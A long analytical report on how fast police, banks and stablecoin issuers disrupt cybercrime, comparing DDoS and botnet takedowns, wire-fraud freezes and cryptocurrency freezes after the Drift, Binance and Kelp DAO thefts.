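The last column converts the model's coefficients into percentages. For example, a coefficient of −0.499 means attacks were at 61 per cent of the predicted level (exp(−0.499) ≈ 0.61). All four falls are statistically significant, but the true effect may be smaller, because attacks often decline around Christmas anyway. The second wave had no significant effect in any dataset.

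Vu and colleagues report that the first wave reduced attacks by 20 to 40 per cent for at most about six weeks. It therefore prevented no more than 8 to 17 days' worth of attacks. In the previous large operation, four years earlier, the FBI seized 15 booter sites. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined five months of traffic around that operation and also found only a temporary drop in attacks.

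The recovery was probably due more to demand than to the return of the seized sites, which had lost most of their visitors. Smaller booters opened, and the two largest, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves. So a large operation can remove half the sites in a market and still leave most of its capacity in place.

Measures aimed at the customers of DDoS-for-hire sites can work while the sites stay online. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements warning people who searched for these sites that DDoS attacks were illegal. The number of attacks on UK targets stopped growing for about six months, while attacks on other countries kept rising. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, but its effect disappeared soon after it ended.

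More recent figures come from companies that sell protection against DDoS attacks, and they conflict. *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the German company Link11 counted 42 per cent fewer attacks on European organisations in the first half of 2026, but that the strongest attacks reached new highs. Police dismantled two of the largest botnets, Aisuru and Kimwolf, in late March, yet *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (CNews, 2026) reports that a Russian company saw no improvement in Russia. Neither company's count can be used to separate the effect of police action from other changes. The FBI is still finding long-running services to shut down. *FBI takes down one of the longest-running DDoS-for-hire services* (Markovic, 2026) reports that in September 2026 it seized the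 domains of NightmareStresser, which customers had used for hundreds of thousands of attacks.

### How long botnets stay down

The best-known botnet takedowns came years after the botnets first appeared, and their effects lasted for very different lengths of time.

| Target | First active | Main action | What defenders removed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrickBot | 2016 | October 2020 | 94% of known servers, by Microsoft's count | Operators added servers within days and continued until early 2022 |
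| Emotet | 2014 | January 2021 | The main command servers; police later deleted the software from infected machines | Returned after about ten months, at first with fewer machines |
| Lumma Stealer | 2022 | May 2025 | About 2,300 domains | Close to its earlier level within about two months |
| Sality | 2003 or earlier | August 2026 | Connections between more than 15,000 infected machines | Too early to judge |

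Removing most of TrickBot's servers did not stop it, because its operators remained free and could rent more. Emotet stayed down longest, after police in eight countries jointly took over its servers and used them to send infected machines an update that deleted the malware. Its operators later rebuilt it, partly by installing it on machines that TrickBot already controlled, so a botnet that survives one operation can undo the results of another.

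A takedown can take a long time to prepare when a botnet, such as Sality, has no central server to seize. Defenders had to study Sality's software in detail and then use its own peer-to-peer connections to separate the infected machines from the operators. Martin (2026), in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, reports that CrowdStrike called this the most complex botnet takedown it had carried out. Removing only some of the infected machines would probably have achieved little, since the rest could have kept passing on instructions.

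Finding and repairing infected machines also takes longer than sinkholing the botnet, according to CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades*. Research cited by Vu and colleagues found that millions of machines remained infected with Conficker, another large botnet, years after defenders sinkholed it. If defenders lose control of the seized domains, an attacker may be able to command those machines again. The seized booter domains, for instance, lapsed in August 2023, and criminals can sometimes buy such domains once they become available.

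Coordinated takedowns do not guarantee a long interruption either. The ransomware group LockBit reappeared one week after an international operation against it. US authorities disrupted the Moobot botnet under a court order in 2024, but it remained in use. *Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity* (Lake, 2026) describes an exposed server that held the botnet's source code and records of active attacks.

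### When waiting for a coordinated strike pays

Defenders have no reason to wait when a worm is spreading, because each doubling adds as many victims as the worm had already infected. An established botnet that has stopped growing does harm at a steadier rate. Seizing a few of its servers may interrupt it briefly, but it also warns the operators, who can move the rest or destroy evidence. Moore and Clayton saw something similar with the rock-phish gang, which added new machines on the days when providers removed many of its old ones.

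By the return-time formula, a strike that takes ten times as long to prepare prevents more harm only if it keeps the botnet down for more than ten times as long. Suppose police can seize some servers after two weeks of preparation, and the operators need three days to recover each time. Repeating these seizures reduces harm by 18 per cent. If police instead prepare for a year and keep the botnet down for ten months, they reduce harm by 45 per cent. But if the botnet returns within a week, as LockBit did, a year of preparation reduces harm by only 2 per cent.

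Nobody knows in advance how long a botnet will stay down, and the cases above don't show whether coordination causes longer interruptions. Police choose which networks to attack together, and those may differ from the rest in size, design or the skill of their operators. The argument for waiting is strongest when defenders can identify something the operators would struggle to replace, such as a peer-to-peer network that took years to build, or when they can arrest the operators. It is weak when the target is a set of domain names that cost a few dollars each. All 48 booters in the first wave lost their domains, yet 25 returned, mostly within days, so the operators' decision to continue or quit seems to have mattered more than losing a domain.

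The number of victims grows while a takedown is delayed. Otto (2026), in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*, describes a joint action in November 2026 against three kinds of malware. One of them, Gootloader, had infected at least 25,000 computers and caused about $28.8 million in losses since 2018. Averaged over eight years, that is about 260 computers and $300,000 for each month of delay. The people and companies harmed never agreed to bear these losses so that a later operation might work better.

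Waiting can also make a takedown less useful. At its peak, Sality gave its operator access to as many as one million machines, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). Defenders cut off 15,000 machines in 2026, 1.5 per cent of that peak, so most of the harm Sality could do had probably happened years earlier.

Police don't always have to choose between a quick strike and a complete one, because they can strike again. The November operation was part of Operation Endgame, an international campaign that has targeted a series of criminal tools since 2024. In June 2026, the campaign seized servers belonging to the password-stealing program StealC and two other services, and recovered 27 million stolen credentials, as Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'*. In November,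 police dismantled another 102 StealC servers. Otto doesn't say whether the operators had set these up since June or police had missed them the first time.

Acting early against software that steals passwords also lets victims be warned sooner. The servers seized in November held the credentials of 6.4 million victims, which the police are now sharing with services that let people check whether they are affected. Until a seizure, many victims don't know they should change their passwords. In the PayPal phishing data, fraud followed password theft by about five days on average, so if police spend months preparing a seizure, the warning will come too late for many victims.

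## Freezing fraudulent bank transfers

A criminal who has stolen a password or persuaded a victim to pay still has to move the money out of reach. Until then, a bank can freeze it in the receiving account, and the process is the same whether a person or a language model wrote the deceptive email. Several countries publish figures on how often freezes succeed, but none of these figures separates out fraud that involved AI. In the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, complaints classed as AI-related account for $893 million of losses, about 4 per cent of the total.

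### The FBI's Financial Fraud Kill Chain

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) has a Recovery Asset Team that runs a process called the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. It often deals with business email compromise, in which criminals imitate or take over an email account to redirect a payment. Suppose a couple buying a house wire the price to an account named in an email that seems to come from their lawyer. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* and a plain-language account, SGR Law's *FBI RAT Goes After Cyber Criminals* (2022), describe what happens next:

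1. The couple notice the fraud and ask their bank to recall the payment. They also ask for a letter of indemnity, which protects the receiving bank if it returns money it should have kept.
2. They file a complaint on IC3's website with the details of both accounts.
3. Software sorts the complaint, and an analyst checks whether it meets the entry criteria.
4. The team sends the details to its contact at the receiving bank and asks for a freeze.
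5. The bank holds whatever is left in the account and replies to the team, which informs the local FBI office.
6. If the freeze came in time, the money goes back to the couple.

If the money has gone abroad, the team passes the case to the FBI's office in that country and to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. FinCEN then contacts its foreign counterpart, but it can only encourage a freeze, because the foreign authority acts under its own law.

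The American Land Title Association, a trade body for companies that insure property sales, published the entry criteria for international cases in *Hit by Wire Transfer Fraud?* (2019). The transfer had to be worth at least $50,000 and no more than 72 hours old, and the bank had to have sent a recall notice through SWIFT, the network banks use for international payment messages. The FBI's *International Kill Chain Process* now mentions only "established thresholds", so the old limits may have changed. A $50,000 minimum would exclude many victims, since the average loss reported to the FBI in 2025 was $20,699. For domestic transfers, the FBI publishes no criteria and tells victims to file a complaint whatever the amount.

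FinCEN (2026) still cites 72 hours, but as the period in which a report is most likely to succeed. The period runs from the transfer to the report, so it mainly limits how long detection can take. Neither agency publishes how long the later steps take.

### Why 58 per cent is not a recovery rate

In 2025, the team started the process for 3,900 incidents in which criminals tried to take $1.16 billion. Banks froze $679 million, which the FBI reports as a 58 per cent success rate. The rate was higher in 2020 and 2024, according to the FBI, and in 2021, according to SGR Law.

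| Year | Attempted theft | Frozen | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $462 million | $380 million | 82% |
| 2021 | $443 million | $329 million | 74% |
| 2024 | $848 million | $562 million | 66% |
| 2025 | $1,164 million | $679 million | 58% |

International transfers, which the team took over in April 2024, explain part of the fall. Subtracting the domestic figures from the 2025 totals gives a success rate of 52 per cent for international cases, compared with 61 per cent for domestic ones. But even the domestic rate is well below those of 2020 and 2021. The FBI also reports more account takeovers, in which a criminal gets into the victim's account and may send 50 or more transfers at once to several banks. The team then needs many freezes to contain one fraud.

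The success rate also depends on which cases the team accepts. If the team took only transfers less than a day old, the rate would probably rise while the amount frozen fell. From 2020 to 2025, the rate dropped by 24 percentage points while the amount frozen grew by 79 per cent.

The frozen money equals about 3 per cent of the $20.877 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2025. The 3,900 incidents are also a small part of the roughly one million complaints. KSL NewsRadio (2026) notes that the process doesn't work for every type of payment, and that the $1.16 billion includes only what was eligible. More than half of reported losses involved cryptocurrency, and banks can't freeze money once it has left the banking system.

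The 3 per cent figure therefore understates how well the process performs its main task. A fairer comparison is with the $3.05 billion that victims lost to business email compromise. The $679 million frozen equals 22 per cent of those losses, but the true share is lower because the frozen money includes other kinds of fraud.

Freezing money doesn't guarantee its return, although the FBI, in its leaflet on domestic cases, calls the 61 per cent a "recovery rate". For money sent abroad, FinCEN publishes both the amount frozen and the amount returned. In the 2025 fiscal year, victims reported $362.6 million to its programme. Foreign partners froze half of that ($182.2 million), and about a quarter ($95.5 million) went back to victims. More of the frozen money may be returned later, but of all the money frozen since 2015, only 56 per cent had gone back to victims by the end of fiscal year 2025.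 Most of those freezes are years old, so slow paperwork is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

### How quickly the money leaves

The FBI doesn't publish success rates by the number of hours since the transfer. This breakdown would give the harm curve for bank fraud and show whether reporting after six hours is much better than reporting after 60. The data might not be precise enough, because FinCEN's list of required details includes the date of the wire but not the time.

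The FBI describes individual cases with widely varying outcomes. In March 2024, home buyers in the Denver area wired $956,342 to a criminal's account and discovered the fraud two days later, but the FBI's team still stopped $955,060. In another case that year, the receiving bank froze $5.1 million of a $6.66 million transfer. The criminals had wired the rest to Spain and China as soon as it arrived, so even a response within an hour would probably have missed it. The FBI chose these cases to illustrate its successes, and they don't show what usually happens.

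Other evidence suggests that most criminals act fast. According to openparliament.ca, a witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that transferred funds usually disappear into other accounts the same day. FNF, an American title insurer, warns that converting money to cryptocurrency cuts the time for a successful freeze from 48–72 hours to 12–24, but gives no data. If both are roughly right, a report on the third day comes too late for most victims, and the 72-hour limit is better seen as the point after which a freeze is seldom worth attempting.

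A freeze can also protect anyone who later pays into the same account. In March 2025, a home buyer in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account, and the team had the account frozen. The next month, a city government in Oregon wired over $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank asked the sending bank to check the payment instructions, and the sending bank recalled the payment.

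Banks can lose much of the time available to stop a fraudulent payment if their recovery teams work only office hours. New Zealand's Banking Ombudsman describes a customer, "Jane", who phoned her bank about a fraud on a Friday evening. The team that could cancel payments did not work at weekends. One of her three payments went through before the team saw the report on Monday morning, and the bank did not contact the receiving banks until Tuesday afternoon. The bank considered this acceptable, and other banks told the ombudsman that their recovery teams also worked standard business hours.

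### Results in Britain and South Korea

Britain has one of the few published figures for how long a step between banks takes. Which?'s *New bank transfer fraud refund scheme sees 86% of losses refunded* reports that the sending firm passed 86 per cent of claims to the receiving firm within two business hours of hearing from the customer. That is fast during the working day, but if business hours are nine to five on weekdays, a claim made at 4 pm on Friday and passed on at 10 am on Monday also meets the two-hour limit, even though 66 hours have passed.

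The sending and receiving firms share the cost of reimbursing victims, so both lose money if they respond slowly. In later figures from Which?, victims got back 88 per cent of the losses that the scheme covers. This rate isn't comparable with the FBI's 58 per cent, because the banks repay customers whether or not they recover anything from the criminal. It also leaves out claims outside the scheme. Firms rejected a third of the about 72,000 claims that victims made between April and June 2025 as out of scope.

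In South Korea, the number of accounts that banks froze over voice phishing (fraud by telephone or text message) rose from 57,990 in 2021 to 102,307 in 2025, while the share of stolen money that victims got back fell from 35.9 to 26.3 per cent (최, 2026, *보이스피싱 피해 1.2조 역대 최대…"송금 전 차단 체계로 바꿔야"*). Criminals often move the money to another account or into cryptocurrency before the freeze. The head of a Korean research institute on consumer finance concludes from these figures that even a quick response after the fraud cannot do better than prevention.

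Older figures make the decline look less dramatic. Lee and Yoo's *Refund Rate Increased but Still Below Half* gives refund rates of 24.6 per cent for 2017, 22.8 per cent for 2018, 28.5 per cent for 2019 and 48.5 per cent for 2020. The 2025 rate was therefore close to its level before the 2020 jump. Freezing far more accounts has not produced a lasting improvement, which supports the institute's argument that banks need to act earlier.

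### Instant payments and deliberate delays

With instant payments, a criminal can empty the first receiving account before the victim notices. One answer is to trace the money to later accounts and freeze it there. In domestic cases, the FBI's team asks for freezes on "second hop" accounts if it knows about them when it starts the process. Brazil's central bank has built tracing into the return mechanism for Pix, the country's instant-payment system. Since 11 May 2026, a new version has traced stolen money through several layers of accounts, according to Jornal de Brasília's *BC esclarece informação sobre Mecanismo Especial de Devolução 2 0 de valores* (2026). Customers can also start a claim through self-service, according to Grupo Amanhã's *Banco Central avalia novas ações antifraude via Pix*. This should avoid delays like Jane's.

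Tracing has to be faster than the criminal's transfers. If each bank takes an hour to answer and the criminal moves the money every ten minutes, someone who asks one bank at a time falls further behind at every step. Automatic tracing can close that gap, but only while the money stays at participating banks.

Banks can also hold the money for a while. South Korean customers can choose a service that delays their transfers by at least three hours, according to Asia Economy's *New Voice Phishing Scams on the Rise*. They can cancel until 30 minutes before the payment goes through, which gives them at least two and a half hours. A separate rule blocks withdrawals and transfers at cash machines for 30 minutes after an account receives 1 million won or more.

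Suppose the criminal moves the money as soon as a hold of length h ends, and the mean time from transfer to freeze is m. Under the formula for uninterrupted attacks, the hold then stops a fraction 1 − exp(−h/m) of the thefts.

| Hold | Thefts stopped if the mean response takes 2 hours | Thefts stopped if it takes 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 22% | 2% |
| 3 hours | 78% | 12% |
| 24 hours | Over 99.9% | 63% |

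A short hold therefore helps only if victims and banks already act quickly. It may help someone who becomes suspicious soon after a phone call ends, but it does almost nothing against a long investment fraud. The FBI warned 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, and 78 per cent of them did not know they were being defrauded. The FBI estimates that these warnings saved $226 million, a third as much as the Kill Chain froze, but the estimate depends on a guess about how much more the victims would have paid.

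The best available evidence on mandatory holds comes from South Korea's cryptocurrency exchanges, which make new customers wait before withdrawing funds. Regulators examined 2,526 exchange accounts that criminals had used for fraud between June and September 2025 and found that 1,490 (59 per cent) had been exempt from the delay (채, 2026, *거래소 출금 지연 뚫렸다…사기계좌 59%가 예외, 송금했다면 은행·거래소·경찰 동시 신고*). Stricter rules have since reduced exemptions to less than 1 per cent.

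If few honest customers had an exemption, the 59 per cent figure would imply that the delay works and that criminals looked for ways round it. If most had one, it would show only that the rule covered hardly anyone. Criminals also used 1,036 accounts that were subject to the delay. A better test would compare how much stolen money left the exempt and delayed accounts, and how much of it exchanges froze.

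Banks can also try to stop a payment before it starts. South Korean banks, telephone companies and police began sharing data on suspected fraud. In nine months, this led to 7,009 suspended accounts and prevented 66.3 billion won in losses, according to Asia Economy's *Voice Phishing Information Sharing Blocks 66.3 Billion Won in Damages*. The prevented losses equal about 7 per cent of nine months' losses at the 2025 rate.

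### Freezing the wrong account

Stopping every suspicious payment would also stop many legitimate ones. A private Korean fraud-checking service flagged 12.19 million transfers in 2025 just before customers sent them. Voice phishing had about 23,000 victims that year, estimated by dividing total losses by the average loss per person. The service also covers other types of fraud, and some warnings must have prevented a crime, but most of the flagged transfers were probably harmless. At that error rate, it is reasonable to show customers a warning they can dismiss, but not to block transfers automatically.

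Freezes after a payment can also harm innocent people. The account owner in the Missouri case was the victim of another scam, and the criminals had told them to forward $1 million to Hong Kong. In South Korea, people can lose the use of their accounts because criminals paid stolen money into them without the owners' involvement. Banks there had no deadline for reviewing an objection until 2026. They must now answer the account holder within five business days, according to Asia Economy's *Account Frozen by Voice Phishing?*.

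Five business days is at least a calendar week, a long time to go without access to wages or rent money and much longer than a bank needs to impose the freeze. South Korea's regulator could publish how many of the 102,307 frozen accounts belonged to innocent people and how long they waited. Without those numbers, nobody can tell whether faster freezes have done too much harm to innocent account holders.

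Criminals can also abuse the return process. In Brazil, they used fraudulent Pix returns to make merchants lose money twice, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Como é a nova regra do Pix que pode ajudar a inibir golpes* (2026). In September 2026, the central bank extended the time for contesting such a return from 30 to 80 days. Merchants who check their accounts only once a month now have a better chance of noticing a fraudulent return before the deadline, and the longer period does not slow the original freeze.

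## Freezing stolen cryptocurrency

A thief who knows a cryptocurrency wallet's private key, the secret code that authorises payments from it, can move the coins at any hour without waiting for a bank to process the payment. Most transfers appear on a blockchain, a public record that anyone can read, so outsiders can often see a large theft within minutes, but few of them can stop it.

### Who can freeze what

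Exchanges, where people buy and sell cryptocurrency, can freeze their customers' accounts. Companies that issue stablecoins, tokens meant to stay worth one dollar, can block their own token in any wallet. Examples are Tether, which issues USDT, and Circle, which issues USDC. Some networks also have an emergency council, a small group that can change the network's software at short notice and so move coins without their holder's key.

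| Who can act | What they can freeze | What they can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | Coins in the accounts they hold | Coins in a wallet the thief controls |
| Stablecoin issuers | Their own token, in any wallet | Other coins the thief has swapped it for |
| Emergency councils | Coins on their own network | Coins that have left for another network |

Bitcoin and ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, have no issuer that could freeze them, so a thief who holds stablecoins has good reason to swap them quickly for one of the two.

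Thieves also use bridges and mixers. A bridge moves value from one blockchain to another, often by locking coins on the first and creating equivalent ones on the second. Many bridges are programs that process transfers without human approval, so nobody can halt a suspicious one. A mixer pools coins from many people and pays them out, which hides whose coins went where. In 2025, thieves sent $2.01 billion through bridges and $650 million through mixers and similar services, according to Global Ledger's *2025 Laundering Race Report* (2026).

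Exchanges may or may not stop money that reaches them through a mixer. Until March 2025, the United States had sanctions on Tornado Cash, a popular mixer, and exchanges automatically froze funds from it. After the sanctions ended, the share of Tornado Cash's outgoing money that went directly to exchanges rose from 0.16 to 4.74 per cent. Exchanges still had the technical means to freeze this money but were no longer legally required to.

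### How quickly thieves move the money

Global Ledger, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, timed the hacks of 2025 in two studies. *How Fast Is Crypto Laundered?* (Global Ledger, 2025) covers the first half of the year, and the later report covers the full year. In both, the company stopped following the money once it entered an exchange or a mixer, because tracing becomes unreliable there. Times in the table are averages, measured from the theft.

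| Measure | First half of 2025 | Whole of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 119 | 255 |
| Amount stolen | $3.01 billion | $4.04 billion |
| First movement of the stolen funds | 15 hours | 17 hours |
| Public report of the hack | 37 hours | 36 hours |
| First deposit at an exchange or mixer | 3.7 days | 5.2 days |
| Last deposit | 8.1 days | 9.3 days |
| Funds moved before the public report | 68.1% of hacks | About 76% |
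| Laundering finished before the public report | 22.7% of hacks | 19.6% |

(The text of the first-half study puts the first deposit at 158 hours, but its chart gives 88 hours, or 3.7 days, which fits the full-year average.)

The average time to the first movement makes the typical thief look slower than they are. In the second half of the year it was 19 hours, but in 58 per cent of cases the first movement came within 15 minutes. The average time to the last deposit is too low, because it includes only thieves who had finished. In the first half, only 68 of the 119 hacks had reached that stage when Global Ledger did its analysis, and the average will rise as the slower ones finish.

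Published figures for the "fastest laundering" conflict because they time different things. In the first half of 2025, the fastest first movement of stolen funds came 4 seconds after the theft, and later that year another thief took only 2 seconds. The 48-second figure measures the time from the first movement to the first deposit, while the figure of 2 minutes 57 seconds measures the time from the theft to the last deposit. Global Ledger also gives 10 seconds for the time from first movement to last deposit, which seems inconsistent with the 48-second figure because the last deposit can't come before the first. The figure of 2 minutes 57 seconds matters most to a defender, because after that there was nothing left to freeze.

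In six hacks, North Korean groups waited an average of 54 minutes before moving the money, which is fast compared with the overall average of 19 hours. Global Ledger describes them as unusually patient because 54 minutes is "3.6× longer" than 15 minutes, but 15 minutes is a cutoff, not an average: 58 per cent of thieves moved the money in less time than that.

The studies also suggest that faster public reports deter thieves from using exchanges. From the first half of the year to the second, thieves' average head start over the public report fell from 23 hours to 11, and the amount they sent to exchanges fell from $453 million to $77 million. Much of the drop in deposits came from thieves stealing less, but the share of stolen money sent to exchanges also halved, from about 15 to 7.5 per cent. Two half-years of data can't show that faster reporting caused this change.

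### Drift: six hours on Circle's own bridge

On 1 April 2026, thieves took about $285 million from Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, in twelve minutes. According to the law firm Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), they had first posed as a trading firm, met Drift's contributors at conferences in several countries, and deposited more than $1 million of their own money to gain trust. They then got approval from members of Drift's security council for transactions they could carry out later. This gave them administrator rights, which they used to list a worthless token as collateral, remove the withdrawal limits and withdraw real assets in 31 transactions.

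Few human teams could have responded within twelve minutes, but the thieves took much longer to move the money to safety. *Should Circle Have Frozen the Drift Exploit Funds?* (Capozzalo and Storaker, 2026) reports that the thieves moved about $232 million in USDC from Solana to Ethereum over six hours, in more than 100 transactions and during US business hours. They used the Cross-Chain Transfer Protocol, a bridge that Circle runs, and Circle did not freeze the money.

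If the money crossed at an even rate, about $39 million left each hour, and a freeze could have caught at most these amounts:

| Time of freeze after the first transfer | USDC still to cross |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | $222 million |
| 1 hour | $193 million |
| 3 hours | $116 million |
| 5 hours | $39 million |

A real freeze would probably have caught less money. The thieves might have swapped their remaining USDC for other coins as soon as Circle blocked one wallet. If they moved most of the money early, the later figures are too high.

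Circle's bridge gave it a second way to intervene. For each transfer, the bridge destroys the tokens on the first blockchain, a Circle service checks this and issues a signed confirmation, and the bridge creates new tokens on the second blockchain. Circle's system therefore confirmed every transfer, though that doesn't mean any employee looked at them. Capozzalo and Storaker argue that creating the new tokens is a form of issuing money, and ask whether Circle should have to screen the recipient at that point.

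The Drift thieves used Circle's bridge even though Circle can freeze the tokens that pass through it. A few months earlier, the head of Allbridge, a competing bridge, had predicted in *The 2026 Laundering Race Report* (Global Ledger, 2026) that hackers would avoid such routes for that reason. The thieves may have judged that Circle was unlikely to act within a few hours, and it did not act in that time.

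### Circle's case for waiting, and its critics

Circle says it freezes tokens only when it has a legal mandate. A good argument for this policy is that a company that blocks wallets on its own judgement decides who may use their money without hearing from the owner or involving a judge. The company may also misread the evidence, since thieves pass coins through wallets and services that other people use.

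ZachXBT, an investigator who traces stolen cryptocurrency, replied that the Drift theft was public knowledge and that Circle had six hours to act. The Block's *Drift says $280M exploit tied to 'sophisticated' admin takeover* (2026) notes that he had also criticised Circle for the opposite failing, after it froze 16 wallets belonging to separate businesses in March without explaining why. Circle later released some of them. He thought the freeze probably stemmed from a US civil lawsuit.

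The two complaints are compatible. If he is right about the lawsuit, waiting for a legal mandate led Circle both to freeze the wallets of businesses that had little to do with one another and to take no action on an obvious theft. A mandate shows that someone with authority has asked for a freeze, but not that the wallet holds stolen money. It does spare Circle from making that judgement, and from some of the blame if the judgement is wrong.

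The law gives Circle little guidance on the bridge. The GENIUS Act, a US statute of July 2025, treats stablecoin issuers as financial institutions. Nine days after the theft, two US agencies proposed rules that would require issuers to run programmes against money laundering and sanctions evasion. The European Union has its own requirements. According to Capozzalo and Storaker, none of these covers the steps an issuer takes to move tokens between blockchains.

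A class action against Circle followed the theft. Law360's *OKCoin Beats $2M Hacker Crypto Theft Suit* reports that, in a related case, a federal judge in California permanently dismissed a proposed class action accusing the exchange OKCoin of enabling thieves. The judge ruled that a lack of certain safeguards did not make the exchange liable for the losses. Circle's critics can make the stronger claim that it directly controlled the stolen tokens and confirmed their transfer. But courts that follow the OKCoin reasoning would give issuers little legal reason to freeze stolen tokens quickly.

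People who work on such cases also attribute delays more to problems of authority than to technology. The Ukrainian police officer in charge of cryptocurrency crime told Global Ledger that in critical incidents most of the time is spent verifying the request, confirming that the sender has authority, and deciding whether the matter is urgent. The head of Recoveris, a recovery company, said that private firms have the tools to respond quickly but lack the power to enforce a freeze. He said that some services will voluntarily hold suspicious funds for a few days, but the police usually need much longer.

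### Binance: a freeze within the hour

The theft of about $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest exchange, on 29 October 2026 provides better evidence that Circle could have acted in time. US investigators attribute the theft to North Korea. The times below come from Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), FintecDaily's *币安63亿美元黑客攻击事件始末* (2026) and Chowdhary's *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (2026).

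| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:05 | The theft begins; most of the money leaves in about 20 minutes |
| About 16:20 | Binance notices unusual transactions |
| 16:38 | Taylor Monahan, a security researcher, alerts Tether |
| Before 17:08 | Tether and Circle start freezing tokens |
| 17:18 | Circle announces that it has frozen more than $800 million |
| About 17:25 | Tether announces that it has frozen more than $1.5 billion |

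For Tether, detection took 33 minutes, and decision and execution together took less than 30. A court order in so short a time would be extraordinary, so Circle and Tether probably acted on their own judgement or at the request of investigators. The Secret Service says its staff identified and froze stolen funds "within minutes of the hack", according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). Circle needed about an hour to freeze $800 million in October, but in April it had let $232 million pass over six hours. Circle had the same power to block wallets on both dates. It may have acted faster in October because Binance was a far larger and better-known victim than Drift, and the April criticism may also have made it readier to act.

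The fast response saved most of the money that a fast response could have saved. The two companies froze $2.3 billion in the first 80 minutes, equal to about four-fifths of the more than $2.9 billion that the United States had helped to freeze, seize or return by 23 November. Much of the other stolen money was impossible to freeze. Two days after the theft, the thieves still held about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether. A response ten times as fast would have saved little of that unless it came before the thieves had moved out of stablecoins or before the money left Binance.

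There was an earlier chance to respond. Binance's investigation found that on 20 October the attackers used a compromised employee computer and the company's internal AI tool to reach two engineers who worked on its wallets. The response took nine days, counted from that break-in. Binance's report, as Chowdhary summarises it, does not establish that an AI model planned or carried out the theft by itself. AI or simpler automation may have helped with the laundering afterwards, since the analysis company Chainalysis saw thousands of transactions in a short time, in a pattern it had not seen before.

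Even Binance could not cut the thieves off at once. According to Bureaucracy Times' *DOJ Seeks $1.17 Billion in Stolen Cryptocurrency* (2026), the thieves had set up blockchain permissions that let them move coins without using the exchange's normal withdrawal system. Suspending withdrawals did not disable those permissions, so Binance also had to revoke them, which added to the execution delay.

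### Kelp DAO: two days to use an emergency power

The second large theft of April 2026 was from Kelp DAO, whose rsETH token represents ether that its owners have locked up to earn rewards. Kelp's bridge relied on a single verifier to confirm messages from other blockchains. On 18 April, the attackers got it to confirm a false message and received 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million but unbacked by any ether. They used the tokens as collateral on lending platforms and borrowed about $236 million in ether.

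The attackers moved 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, to Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum to make transactions cheaper. No issuer could freeze it, but Arbitrum has a security council of twelve people, and any nine of them can change the network's core software. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains how they used this power:

1. They changed the contract that passes messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum, adding a function that could imitate any sender.
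2. They used the function to send a transaction that appeared to come from the attackers' address and moved the ether to an address the attackers could not use.
3. They restored the original contract.

All three steps took place in one Ethereum transaction, and the network kept running. The notice dates the action to 11:26 pm Eastern time on 21 April, but The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared at 12:26 am on 21 April, so the council must have acted late on 20 April.

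The council froze about a quarter of the $292 million, or 30 per cent of the ether the attackers had borrowed, roughly two to three days after the theft. Contributors needed some of that time to prepare the code, and council members needed some to check it. But one member also described "countless hours of debates" on technical, practical, ethical and political questions. The freeze succeeded only because the attackers had not moved the ether in the meantime.

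Delegates who discussed the action on Arbitrum's forum mostly praised it, but several asked for written rules. The council had no published criteria for when it may take someone's coins, who may ask it to, or what it must disclose afterwards. The function it added could have impersonated anyone, and one delegate pointed out that nine people can therefore change the basic assumptions of a network that holds billions of dollars. Another proposed judging the council's speed by the time between identifying the theft and freezing the money. The dates of the theft and the freeze suggest that this took days, which under the delegate's test would be a reason to revisit the monitoring or the nine-signature threshold, whereas a gap of hours would mean that the system worked well.

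The next emergency action took about as long. According to Arbitrum's notice of 24 May, the council learned of a software flaw at 00:24 on 22 May and finished fixing it at 18:50 on 24 May, just over 66 hours later. No funds were at risk, so the council had less reason to hurry, but nine people may need two or three days to review and sign any change. Agreeing on criteria in advance would remove some of the debate without giving the council any new power.

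A partial freeze can also prompt attackers to move the remaining money. Shortly after the council acted, the attackers moved about $175 million into two new wallets and began sending it through services that hide its origin, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hackers Behind $300 Million Crypto Theft Now Laundering Loot* (2026). They might have done this on the same day anyway. Even if the freeze prompted them, the council still gained from acting, because no one else had managed to block the $175 million in the previous two days.

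### Who gets the frozen money

More than one group soon claimed the ether frozen on Arbitrum. Lending platforms and other companies had set up a relief fund for the victims, called DeFi United. The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reports that holders of Arbitrum's governance token cast 90.96 per cent of their votes in favour of sending the ether to the fund, in a vote that ended in early May. But on 1 May, lawyers had served a restraining notice on behalf of families who hold unpaid US court judgments against North Korea. Unchained puts their claims at more than $877 million before interest. Investigators had publicly blamed a North Korean group for the theft, so the families argued that the ether was North Korean property that they could collect.

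Aave, the lending platform that was to receive the ether for the fund, asked the court to lift the notice. On 8 May, Judge Margaret Garnett ruled that Arbitrum could transfer the ether to a wallet controlled by Aave's company without breaching the notice, according to Bankless. The Defiant explains that the ruling did not decide whether the families can eventually take the ether.

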